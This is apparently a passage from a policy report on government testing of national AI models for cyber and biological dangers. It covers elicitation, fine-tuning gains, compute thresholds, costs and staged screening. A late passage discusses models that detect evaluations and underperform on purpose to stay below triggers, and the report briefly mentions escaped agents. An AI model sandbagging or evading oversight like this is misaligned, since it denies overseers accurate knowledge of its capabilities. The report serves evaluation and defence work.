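An attacker can also let the model keep trying. OpenAI estimated the chance of at least one success in k attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α), where p is the chance of success on a single attempt. The exponent α is below 1 if the model tends to repeat its mistakes. With a 10% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 65% if the attempts are independent (α = 1), but only 28% if α is 0.5. By this method, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching downloaded code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attacks on a live network would probably alert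 the defenders.

### What OpenAI concluded

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not significantly advance the frontier. It judged the marginal risk small, and the result contributed to its decision to publish the weights. OpenAI was judging its own product, but its test was much harder than a light check.

The study may still have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. OpenAI's training data was fairly small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The study also used basic tools, and other researchers had already improved results with software that divides a long task among several agents. The company warned that open-weight models could eventually reach its High level through a series of small steps. If progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models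 might reach it.

### A much larger gain in 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro uses the same base model as Kimi K3, with substantially more computing spent on the later stages of training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Its hacking scores are therefore a good measure of how much additional training can improve the same base model.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how Moonshot's test works. The model receives a program with a recently disclosed flaw, such as the Linux kernel, together with its source code and a short hint. The program's usual protections are switched on. To pass, the model has to run code of its own choice on the target, and it gets three attempts. Moonshot also trained a version of K3.1 Pro without removing hacking-related data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

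| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the hacking-related data left in | 90.5% |

The version with all the data had odds of success of about 9.5 to 1, roughly 19 times Kimi K3's odds of 1 to 2. According to Maier, Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks among the many others in its reinforcement learning. Maier infers that nobody set out to make the model better at hacking.

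OpenAI's result for gpt-oss therefore does not apply to every model. gpt-oss had already received most of the training that helps with hacking, while Kimi K3 evidently still had a lot to gain from more of it. Some national models may be more like Kimi K3. LG AI Research reported a large improvement in K-EXAONE after only eight more weeks of training, and DeepSeek's first update to R1 more than doubled the model's score on one set of hacking exercises.

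Few outsiders would have the resources to repeat this work. Moonshot is a large developer, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. A criminal group that could afford the work would have little reason to start from K-EXAONE when K3.1 Pro is free to download.

Fine-tuning may achieve more on a smaller budget when a stronger model is available to learn from. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) found that open-weight models became more capable of harmful chemistry after training on a frontier model's outputs. If the same holds for other models and fields, fine-tuning could raise a released model's capabilities further as frontier models improve, even though the released weights stay the same.

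### South Korea trains models for attack and defence

South Korea's government is sponsoring training that adds hacking skill. The science ministry first aimed to launch its cybersecurity model by the end of 2026, Telecompaper reported, but under the tender it opened on July 22, the final evaluation is due in July 2027 (방, 2026, *정부, 보안특화 AI 내년 7월까지 개발*).

The winning group, led by Naver Cloud, plans one model specialised in attack and another in defence. It will base them on Naver's HyperCLOVA X and LG's EXAONE (박, 2026, *K-시큐리티 살릴 보안 AI…'성능' 입증이 관건*). Both are to be in the 700-billion-parameter class, about the size of K-EXAONE 2.0 (김, 2026, *네이버클라우드, 정부 보안 특화 AI 사업자 선정…공격·방어 '투트랙' 개발*). The group planned to start work on September 18, train the two models on the same security data in different ways, and then check them against each other (박, 2026, *네이버-LG, 18일 보안 특화 AI 개발 착수…“세계 1위 도전”*).

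Neither model appears to be out yet, and there is no published safety test of either. In late November, *보안 특화 AI, 사업화 청사진 마련해야* (박, 2026) described a project still in development. Critics wanted a clearer business plan so that participating security companies would be willing to share their most valuable data, on which the models' performance may depend.

The project has far more computing power than the attacker OpenAI imagined. The state's contribution is 256 Nvidia B200 chips for ten months, which 방 values at 20 to 30 billion won (about $15 million to $22 million). Naver is adding 4,000 of its own chips, worth about 200 billion won, according to *2000억 투입한 네이버, '보파모'로 사업보국 실현* (장, 2026). The small gain OpenAI measured in gpt-oss is therefore a poor guide to how much fine-tuning could raise these models' capabilities. Moonshot's result is a better guide to the risk, although HyperCLOVA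 X and EXAONE may respond differently from Kimi K3.

South Korea has good reason to want better defences. Reports of security incidents to its internet security agency rose from 287 in 2017 to 2,383 in 2025, according to 류 (2026), in *과기정통부 "AI가 찾는 취약점 급증…독자 보안 모델로 대응"*. A model that can attack a practice network can show a hospital or power company where it is vulnerable. The ministry's tender favours open source, and the ministry wrote it before choosing a group that plans a separate attack model. The greater concern is that if that model's weights became public, criminals could use it as easily as the security companies it is meant to help.

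The ministry will review progress every five months, so the first review should fall around February 2027. According to 방, the criteria include whether the project meets its goals and how novel its results are. The review would also be a convenient time to test for dangerous capabilities, before anyone publishes the weights. Much of this testing may happen anyway, since 박 reports calls to compare the new models with commercial ones at finding and confirming flaws and analysing attacks. Those scores would also indicate how useful the models could be to an intruder.

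### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro openly, Moonshot removed security-related data from two stages of its training and kept ordinary programming tasks. This lowered the model's hacking score by 9.5 points, raising the share of tasks it failed from 9.5% to 19%. But it undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Finding a flaw takes much the same skill as understanding and fixing a program, so a developer that wants a good programming model can probably remove only part of its hacking ability.

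Moonshot also aimed only to avoid releasing open weights that extended the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and it said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Its scores for the less restricted version show roughly how much hacking ability someone with Moonshot's resources could regain by putting the security data back, but not how much a smaller team could.

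Biology may suit this approach better, because some of the dangerous knowledge is in specialised documents that a general model doesn't need. However, OpenAI filtered and halved gpt-oss's biology data with little visible effect, since the model still matched o4-mini in biology. A model trained on half as many biology texts can still learn most of the subject.

OpenAI also found this result somewhat reassuring, because if training on less biology had not made gpt-oss noticeably worse, an attacker might gain little by training it on more. Yet elsewhere the paper lists restoring the filtered documents as a possible source of further gains, so the question remains open. The paper also cites a more hopeful study, *Deep ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025), which concludes that filtering the initial training data makes an open-weight model's safeguards resistant to tampering. Both findings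 could be right if filtering works only when it removes the relevant material thoroughly, and removing half is not enough.

Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data can be less effective if the model has a web browser, because it can look up some of what it never learned. Testers should therefore give a filtered model a browser before judging whether the filtering worked. Filtering is most likely to help when the dangerous knowledge is hard to find online. A government that pays for a national model can require filtering from the start.

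### How large a margin to allow

Testers can make some of the likely improvements themselves before testing the model. They should remove the refusals, since no sensible margin could cover gpt-oss's jump from zero to above the expert score. They should also give the model a browser and the kind of software attackers use. The margin then has to cover only what better tools and further training might add later.

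Two results give a rough minimum for that margin. In the UK AI Security Institute's programming tests, the best outside software raised the success rate by almost 40% relative to a basic setup. OpenAI's additional methods for hacking added at most four percentage points. If a model becomes hazardous at a score of 50% on some test, one that scores 33% with basic tools could reach about that level (33 × 1.4 + 4) without major new training. A government could order a full examination once a model scores about two-thirds of the hazardous level. This calculation combines different tests, and both results are more than a year old. Attackers' software has improved since, so the evidence supports a trigger no higher than two-thirds.

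In biology, that margin may be enough if testers have already removed the model's refusals and given it a browser, because those two changes produced most of the gain in gpt-oss. But the evidence is thin, since it comes from one model in 2025.

In hacking, the same margin would not cover a large new round of training. If a government widened the margin to allow for a 19-fold increase in the odds, it would have to examine every model that scored 5% on a test where 50% is considered hazardous. Almost any competent model would score that high, so the screening test would be useless. It makes more sense to set the margin for cheap improvements and test again after any major training, especially in security or biology. South Korea's ministry will know when that training happens because it is lending the chips.

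## Which national models present rules and institutes would test

Lawmakers in the European Union, South Korea and California use the size of a training run to decide which models need the most scrutiny. The national models whose training size is public fall below all of these thresholds. South Korea's safety institute has also never tested a model before release, so a South Korean national model can be released without a government test for dangerous capabilities.

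### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate of training compute is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use × training tokens

The six is roughly the number of operations needed per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how the parameter should change afterwards takes about twice as many, or four more.

The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters, all of which are used for every token, and its developers trained the original version on about 15 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24, operations. The table compares this with the first K-EXAONE and DeepSeek V3.

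| Model | Parameters in use | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% | 3.3% |
| K-EXAONE (first version) | 23 billion | 11 trillion | 1.5 × 10^24 | 15% | 1.5% |

The formula covers the main stage of training but not most of the reinforcement learning that may follow. Even so, the true total for Apertus would have to be almost 60% higher than the estimate to reach 10^25. K-EXAONE 2.0 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, so LG would have had to train it on about 45 trillion tokens to reach 10^25.

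A government that supplies the chips can estimate training compute itself. An Nvidia B200 can do about 2.2 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. South Korea's science ministry is lending each contest team roughly 1,000 B200s, which at this rate could do 1.4 × 10^25 operations in six months. A contest model could soon pass 10^25, although teams also need some of that time for experiments. The planned frontier programme will have 10,000 newer processors. Even if each were no faster than a B200, together they could do more than 10^26 operations in six months.

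### The European threshold

Under the EU's AI Act, the strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as of July 27, 2026, sets the compute threshold at 10^25 operations. The law presumes that a model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks. But crossing the threshold does not automatically lead to a government test.

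The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, so the Commission may hear about a model while it is still in training. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. A national programme that had used a lot of compute to train a weak model might win that argument.

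The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, but only if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, and the model's reach among businesses and other users.

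This power is of limited use for national models because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A national model a year behind the frontier would not normally qualify on capability, even if it could help a novice make a weapon. The Commission would have a better case if the model had very many users. Apertus, at 63% of the threshold, is therefore outside the strictest rules unless the Commission makes an unusual decision to include it.

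### South Korea and California

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, together with a decree that fills in the details. The decree sets three conditions for "high-performance AI", and a model must meet all of them, as Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, explains:

- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It represents state-of-the-art technology.
- It could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights.

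The first K-EXAONE would have needed about 66 times as much compute to meet the first condition. The Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that no model in the world yet met it, although the government expected some to meet it soon. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* argues that the decree deliberately narrowed the law to cover as few organisations as possible.

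The second condition could matter more as South Korea's models grow. If the ministry takes "state-of-the-art" to mean among the best available, a model behind the frontier is exempt however much compute it used. That could exempt models from the new frontier programme, which aims to compete with Chinese open models that trail the frontier. If the ministry means only that the model uses modern methods, K-EXAONE would probably meet this condition already.

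A developer whose model meets all three conditions must manage the model's risks throughout its life. The developer has to look for possible misuse, partly through red-teaming, and give the assessment to people independent of the development team. It must also report serious incidents to the ministry within 24 hours. But it has up to three months to submit its safety documents after determining that a model qualifies, and the rules do not provide for a government test before release.

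The penalties are small. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* puts the maximum fine for ignoring a corrective order at 30 million won, or about $22,000. The ministry has promised not to impose fines in the first year. The chips it lends one contest team for six months are worth more than a thousand times the maximum fine, so the threat of losing them would give a national model's developer a much stronger incentive to comply.

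California's SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Developers of models above that threshold must publish information about them, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The state does not test the models itself. Apertus and the first K-EXAONE are far below the computing threshold, and a public university would be unlikely to reach the revenue threshold.

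### Is compute a good trigger?

Compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody can measure a model's capabilities until the model exists. Officials can check the estimate against chip records, and a developer cannot lower it by deliberately doing badly on a test. A compute threshold also spares small projects from having to prove that they are harmless. The EU's lawmakers wanted thresholds to be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risk, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111*.

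That prediction gets worse as training methods improve. The first K-EXAONE used less than half of DeepSeek V3's compute and still beat it on graduate-level science questions. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds every year (a hypothetical rate), matching a model trained with 10^26 operations would take 1.1 × 10^25 operations after two years. After three years it would take 3.7 × 10^24, which is less than Apertus has already used.

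Training compute excludes the computing power that K-EXAONE uses for step-by-step reasoning each time someone runs it, though this reasoning explains part of that lead. It also excludes the computing power an attacker uses to run a model repeatedly until one attempt succeeds.

A lower threshold would not solve the problem. A threshold of 5 × 10^24 would cover Apertus but miss the first K-EXAONE, which is probably more capable even though Apertus used about four times as much compute. A threshold of 10^24 would cover both, along with many harmless models. The Commission must update the EU's thresholds when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary, but wherever a single threshold is set, compute will still be an unreliable guide to which models are more capable.

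South Korea's planned hacking models show that compute can be a poor measure of danger. The state is contributing 256 B200s for ten months, enough for about 6 × 10^24 operations. The model would stay well below 10^26 operations unless Naver also used most of its own 4,000 chips on it for much of that time. Yet it will be the national model with the clearest reason for testing, because the group is training it to attack computer systems.

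Compute is therefore more useful for learning about large projects early than for deciding which models are safe. A state that funds a national model already knows about the project, so it has little need for a compute threshold to alert it. The state can look at what the developer is training the model to do and run a short capability test.

### The American pre-release scheme

The US federal government chose a capability threshold instead. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order covers cybersecurity and leaves out biological weapons. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the scheme works as follows:

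1. Agencies develop classified benchmarks of advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses them to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
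4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that they can use the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure.

Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It also notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Companies may therefore worry about the consequences of refusing a review, even though they are free to refuse.

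Officials met the August 1 deadline for the scheme but did not disclose its contents (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Keeping the test questions secret stops developers from training on them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors, which would keep the details among people with security clearance.

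On August 4, the White House discussed the scheme with executives from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other companies. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that open models would be exempt. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* reports only that the meeting discussed exempting them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published.

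An exemption for open models would usually do little harm while they trail the closed frontier, and the government can download them after release, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. But if an open-weight model reached the threshold, nobody could recall its weights after a bad test result, so the exemption would apply where an early test is most valuable.

K-EXAONE 2.0 and Apertus would fall outside the American scheme even without this exemption, because neither is likely to have state-of-the-art cyber capabilities. If South Korea or Switzerland adopted the same rules for its own developers, it would test none of its current national models. Other governments cannot judge whether that result is sensible while the American threshold is classified, because they cannot tell how dangerous a model near it is.

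### South Korea's testing record

South Korea has both national models and a public institute to test them. But all 42 models that its AI Safety Institute had evaluated by April 2026 were already public, as the science ministry confirmed to Money Today in August. No company has ever given the institute early access to test a model's hacking abilities, and the country has no legal or institutional procedure for such access.

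The institute tested its 42 models before the four from the contest's second round came out in July 2026, so it could not have included them. It could have tested the first K-EXAONE, which LG released at the end of December 2025. 이 does not say whether any contest models were on the list. People in the industry suspect that the institute was reluctant to reveal how far those models trail foreign ones, which suggests that some were tested, but this is weak evidence.

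Kanana, from the internet company Kakao, is the only model the institute has named in its published results. The institute evaluated it with the Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards body. In December 2025 the ministry announced that Kanana Essence 1.5 had scored higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3 on various safety benchmarks, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Both foreign models dated from 2024, so the comparison was already out of date. Kakao is not one of the contest's teams.

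The Korea AI Safety Institute has published no result on chemical or biological weapons for a named Korean model, although its remit includes them. Its joint report with Singapore gives detailed figures, but it labels the models A, B and C and covers careless handling of data rather than help with an attack.

New agreements may give the institute more experience with the strongest systems. In June 2026 it agreed with OpenAI to share methods and benchmarks for high-risk fields. The next day, the ministry signed an agreement with Anthropic that includes red-teaming AI agents. Neither agreement gives the institute access to South Korea's own models.

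Parliament could close part of this gap. Members submitted nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act between June 22 and August 3, 2026 (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One, from Kim Sung-won and nine colleagues, would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. The government would then not have to rely on the 10^26 threshold, but someone would still have to test a model to know whether to designate it. Another bill would require public bodies to review the security of AI before they use it and to control its access to their systems. For a translation model in a ministry, that review would probably be more useful than testing whether the model can help someone make weapons.

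The ministry can test the contest's models without waiting for a new law. The teams already hand them over for the contest's own assessment, so the institute could run a short capability test at that stage.

### Published tests in other countries

The South Korean ministry defended its record by telling Money Today that governments very rarely publish evaluations of commercial models. It said the UK had done so only twice, both times with the United States, and that Japan, Singapore, the EU, Canada, France and Australia never had. The UK count looks too low. The same article describes a British report on an OpenAI model that the UK institute tested before release. The model completed a simulated 32-step network attack in two of ten attempts. The UK institute has also published its own results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

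None of those is a national model. No government appears to have published a dangerous-capability test of a national model that it sponsors. South Korea's Kanana evaluation is the closest, but it measured safety benchmarks, not dangerous capabilities, and Kanana is a private company's model. LG's own safety results for K-EXAONE 2.0 also cover only content safety.

Governments may have tested these models and kept the results secret for security reasons, as the United States did for months with its early tests of DeepSeek R1. But secret results cannot reassure another country that wants to use a model, and outsiders cannot judge whether a ministry has examined its own project fairly. The UK may face this issue next, because it has one of the most experienced testing institutes and Cosine plans to train Lumen Sovereign on a British public supercomputer.

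## What testing costs, how long capacity takes to build, and staged testing

Running an automated test on a national model costs a government very little. Most of the money goes on the specialists who write the tests, interpret the results and take over testing when a score is worrying. A new institute needs about a year to produce much useful work, and whether a government can wait for a warning before it starts hiring depends on that delay. Staged testing reduces costs by giving every model a cheap screening test and sending only those that score near a hazardous level to experts.

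### The price of a test

In AISI's cyber study, one run of the simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens. AISI made ten runs per model, which comes to about $460 for GLM-5.2. It also gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At the same price per token, those 350 attempts would add about $400 at most. A government could therefore repeat the study on a national model as cheap to run as GLM-5.2 for less than $900 in computing.

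Staff cost far more than computing. The Washington think tank IFP estimated what it would cost CAISI, the US government's testing centre, to do everything the Trump administration has asked of it. IFP puts the full cost of one technical post at about $350,000 a year. Developing tests and standards would cost $24.6 million a year, enough for about 70 such posts, and monitoring the field and running the tests would cost another $13.7 million. Computing would add only 8% to the cost of staff and overheads. IFP wants Congress to expand CAISI, and it consulted evaluation organisations for its figures, so its totals may be too high. Even if the true totals are half as large, staff would still cost far more than computing.

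IFP expects a finished test to last many years before it needs a major update. That seems optimistic for frontier models, because many routine cybersecurity tests are already too easy for them. But a country whose models are behind the frontier can use old tests for longer, because a test that is too easy for Claude Fable 5.2 may still distinguish K-EXAONE from Apertus.

Salaries give a rough idea of the cost of expert red-teaming. At IFP's rate, a specialist costs about $6,700 a week, so ten working for four weeks would cost about $270,000. That would not buy very broad coverage. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says that red-teaming often covers fewer subjects than automated tests, and that testers usually try each scenario only once.

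Human trials are the slowest and probably the most expensive tests. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the eight-week trial with 153 novices as the largest and longest of its kind. If everyone had attended all 39 four-hour sessions, they would have spent almost 24,000 hours in the laboratory. Paying them a hypothetical $25 an hour would have cost about $600,000, not counting staff, equipment or materials. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, the trial took place in the summer of 2025. The results came out the following February, after developers had replaced the models it used.

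A state that already owns laboratories can save some of this money. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recruited volunteers from the staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government weapons laboratory. They had to insert DNA into *E. coli* bacteria and get the bacteria to produce a small, harmless protein fragment, and none of them had done this kind of work before.

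A full examination with both red-teaming and a human trial could easily cost $1 million. That is almost a fifth of the reported cost of DeepSeek V3's final training, which supports the complaint that heavy testing burdens small projects. For a team in South Korea's contest, it is only about 3% of the value of the chips the ministry lends it for six months.

### Budgets for testing and for building

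CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP puts the total nearer $15 million because the centre also has a loan. IFP estimates that a minimal version of CAISI would need $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million. The White House has asked Congress for $27 million for 2027. Jay Obernolte, the congressman whose bill would give CAISI a permanent legal basis, thinks it will need closer to $100 million, although the bill provides $20 million.

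The UK spends more. Its science department, DSIT, planned £66 million for the AI Security Institute in 2025–26, then £60 million a year until 2029–30. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October 2026. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the UK's effort as a share of government spending.

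British spending on domestic AI is on a similar scale. DSIT's annual report says the government has backed its Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million, about twice the institute's planned budget for the four years to 2029–30. The October package also includes £295 million for defences against biological and cyber threats. The UK is paying for both testing and these defences, though supporters of light checks sometimes present such defences as a better use of money.

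South Korea could easily afford a testing institute. Each year, IFP's minimal version would cost less than 1% of the 4.7 trillion won that the state plans to put into its frontier programme. For a small country whose only national model costs about as much to train as V3 did, the same institute would cost almost five times as much each year as the training run. Such a country has good reason to share an institute with others.

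Funding a testing body does not guarantee that it can hire the staff it needs. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. IFP assumes a salary of about $195,000 for each technical post. South Korea offers up to $1.1 million to AI researchers who return from abroad to build models. A government that pays its testers a fifth of what it pays its developers may struggle to hire testers who can draw out a model's capabilities as well as the developers can.

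### From founding to a useful test

The UK institute opened in November 2023. In its first year it published results for four language models, tested several others before release and built Inspect, an open-source program for running evaluations. That is the fastest well-documented start, and the institute had strong political support and the cooperation of the leading companies. It still makes serious mistakes, as the July 2026 incident with its escaped agents showed.

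South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 and was testing models within about three months. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists South Korea among the participants in a joint exercise published in February 2025. But the institute's only published result for a named Korean model, the content-safety comparison of Kanana, came ten months after that. The institute learned to run other people's tests quickly, but this gives little indication of how long it takes to build expert testing.

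Germany has barely begun. Three months after the government's decision in June 2026, there was still no agreement on what the institute should do. Wählisch reports that Bitkom, the digital industry association, wants it to concentrate on threats from frontier models, while researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to cover privacy, employment and healthcare too. With the wider remit, the institute would probably take longer to develop tests for weapons and cyberattacks unless it had more staff.

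### Build time against warning time

A government can treat the first hazardous frontier model as its warning, and start building an institute only then, if:

time to build + time to test < lag

Suppose a government needs three months to choose a site, a director and a remit, another 12 months to get as far as the UK institute did in its first year, and two months for a complete examination. It would need 17 months if it started from nothing, but only two if it already had an experienced team. The table applies these figures to a slow follower and to a country that has just multiplied its programme's computing power.

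| | Slow follower | Large new project |
|---|---|---|
| Lag behind the frontier | 24 months | 4 months |
| Result if the government starts from nothing | Ready 7 months early | 13 months late |
| Result if it already has a team | Ready 22 months early | 2 months early |

The slow follower can wait for the warning before building testing capacity, provided it then acts at once and its lag does not shrink, but the country with the large new project cannot. K-EXAONE 2.0's estimated lag of 15 months is between theirs, and a government that started from nothing at the warning would have its testing ready two months late. The estimates are uncertain by more than two months, so South Korea was sensible not to wait.

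The warning for biology came in May 2025, when Anthropic began to treat a model as possibly hazardous. Germany decided to found its institute 13 months later. On the schedule above, the institute would complete its first full examination in November 2027. Even a national model 24 months behind the frontier would have reached the level of Anthropic's model by May 2027, six months earlier.

The argument for building capacity early therefore holds for full testing in most countries with ambitious programmes. It is much weaker for automated tests, which South Korea's institute was running within months of opening. Supporters of light checks can fairly say that a government without an institute should start with automated tests and add experts as its models improve.

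### How staged testing works

The UK institute has described an arrangement of this kind, with three stages:

| Stage | What testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests in many fields | A few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report |
| Standard | Prompting by hand, new ways around safeguards and some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming and sometimes a human uplift study | Several weeks |

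A model moves up a stage when its results are surprising or worrying. The institute described these stages as a work in progress and an ideal, so it may not follow them for every model.

A government would need to change what triggers the standard stage before using this scheme for a national model. In the UK version, a model moves to that stage when a light test suggests that it has improved on the best earlier systems in a dangerous field. A national model behind the frontier will almost never do that, even if it can help a novice make a weapon. The trigger therefore has to be a fixed level of capability, set some way below the level considered hazardous.

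Human studies can help set that level. If novices start to benefit from models that score about 60% on an automated biology test, the government can use that score as its estimated threshold. It can then apply the cheap automated test to later models, so one expensive human study can inform decisions about many models.

A model should be retested after major changes, but the UK institute adds that outside developments can justify a retest even if the developer has changed nothing. For example, when attackers began to use the hacking framework Artex, every open-weight model potentially became more useful to them. A government could rerun its old models in the new framework for a few hundred dollars each.

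### A worked example

Suppose a government estimates that a model becomes hazardous at a score of 60% on its cybersecurity screening test (the scores here are invented). The earlier allowance for cheap improvements assumed that better tools raise a model's score by 40% of its original value and other methods add four points, so the trigger is (60 − 4) / 1.4, or 40%.

The government also has to decide when to test again. The model scores 22% in January, and earlier versions gained about two points a month. To be cautious, the government assumes that progress could double to four points a month, so the model could reach the 40% trigger in (40 − 22) / 4 = 4.5 months. Screening takes two weeks, so the next test should start after four months.

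| Month | Event | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | First screening test | 22% | Release, and test again in May |
| May | Scheduled retest | 30% | Release the update, and test again in July |
| June | Developer finishes extra security training | 43% | Hold the new version and begin a full examination |
| August | Experts finish, after fine-tuning the model and adding the best tools | 54% | Allow a hosted service, but hold back the weights |

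The interval between tests falls from four months to two after the May test because the model is closer to the trigger. The June test comes a month early because the extra training counts as a major change. In August the model is still six points below the hazardous level, but it gained 13 in its last round of training. The government therefore allows only a hosted service, which it can withdraw if the model later proves more capable than the experts found.

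Staged testing mostly saves experts' time. If a country has ten releases a year and two of them reach the trigger, ten specialists who spend four weeks on each examination will work 80 person-weeks instead of 400. The country still has to pay those specialists for the rest of the year, unless they have other work or belong to a shared institute. Staged testing therefore addresses the complaint that heavy tests delay harmless models, but it does much less to reduce the cost of having an institute.

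### How screening can go wrong

The most serious error is to pass a dangerous model, because no expert will then look at it. The most likely cause is weak elicitation. IFP points out that results increasingly depend on the software around a model, and testers have to experiment to find the best setup. They also have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to learn whether it failed because it lacked the skill or because a question was faulty. If inexperienced testers in the example had scored a model at 32% when a competent team would have scored it at 45%, they would have passed a model that needed a full examination. The safety margin would not have helped, because it was meant to cover improvements after release.

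Access to the right version of the model makes this error less likely. The UK institute wants a version that does not refuse requests, permission to fine-tune it, and regular discussions with the people who know the model best. A private company can decline all of this, but a ministry that lends chips to a national programme can make it a condition of the loan.

A screening test can also miss a danger because it covers the wrong skills. The AI Security Institute has found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a model that scores poorly at breaking encryption may still be good at attacking websites. Covering more areas costs little when the tests are automated.

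Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions. A contaminated national model scores too high, which usually leads only to an unnecessary examination. Contamination is more dangerous when it raises the score of a foreign model that the government uses for comparison. Suppose a national model scores 35%, while a contaminated DeepSeek model scores 45% but would score only 30% on fresh questions. The government would conclude that its model adds nothing to what attackers can already download, even though its model is the stronger of the two. Testers can prevent this by keeping the questions private.

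Some models can also tell when they are being tested, and Tse and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly do this and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that did badly on purpose could stay below any trigger. National models may be less prone to this because they are less capable, but if they follow the frontier in other skills, they will probably follow it in this one. Testers can look for suspicious gaps in skill, such as when a model writes excellent software but fails simple hacking exercises. They can also fine-tune the model on a few similar exercises, since a sudden large improvement would suggest that it already had the skill.

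Biology screening currently has the opposite problem of raising too many alarms. METR notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Yet the laboratory trial that followed found that AI help had no significant effect on whether novices completed the core tasks. Several South Korean models now match or exceed o3 in general ability, so a trigger based on such questions would probably send them all to full examination. A government could raise the trigger, but the trial was too small to show by how much. The UK institute likewise treats it as an open question how well results from one stage predict those of the next.

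### What a government can borrow

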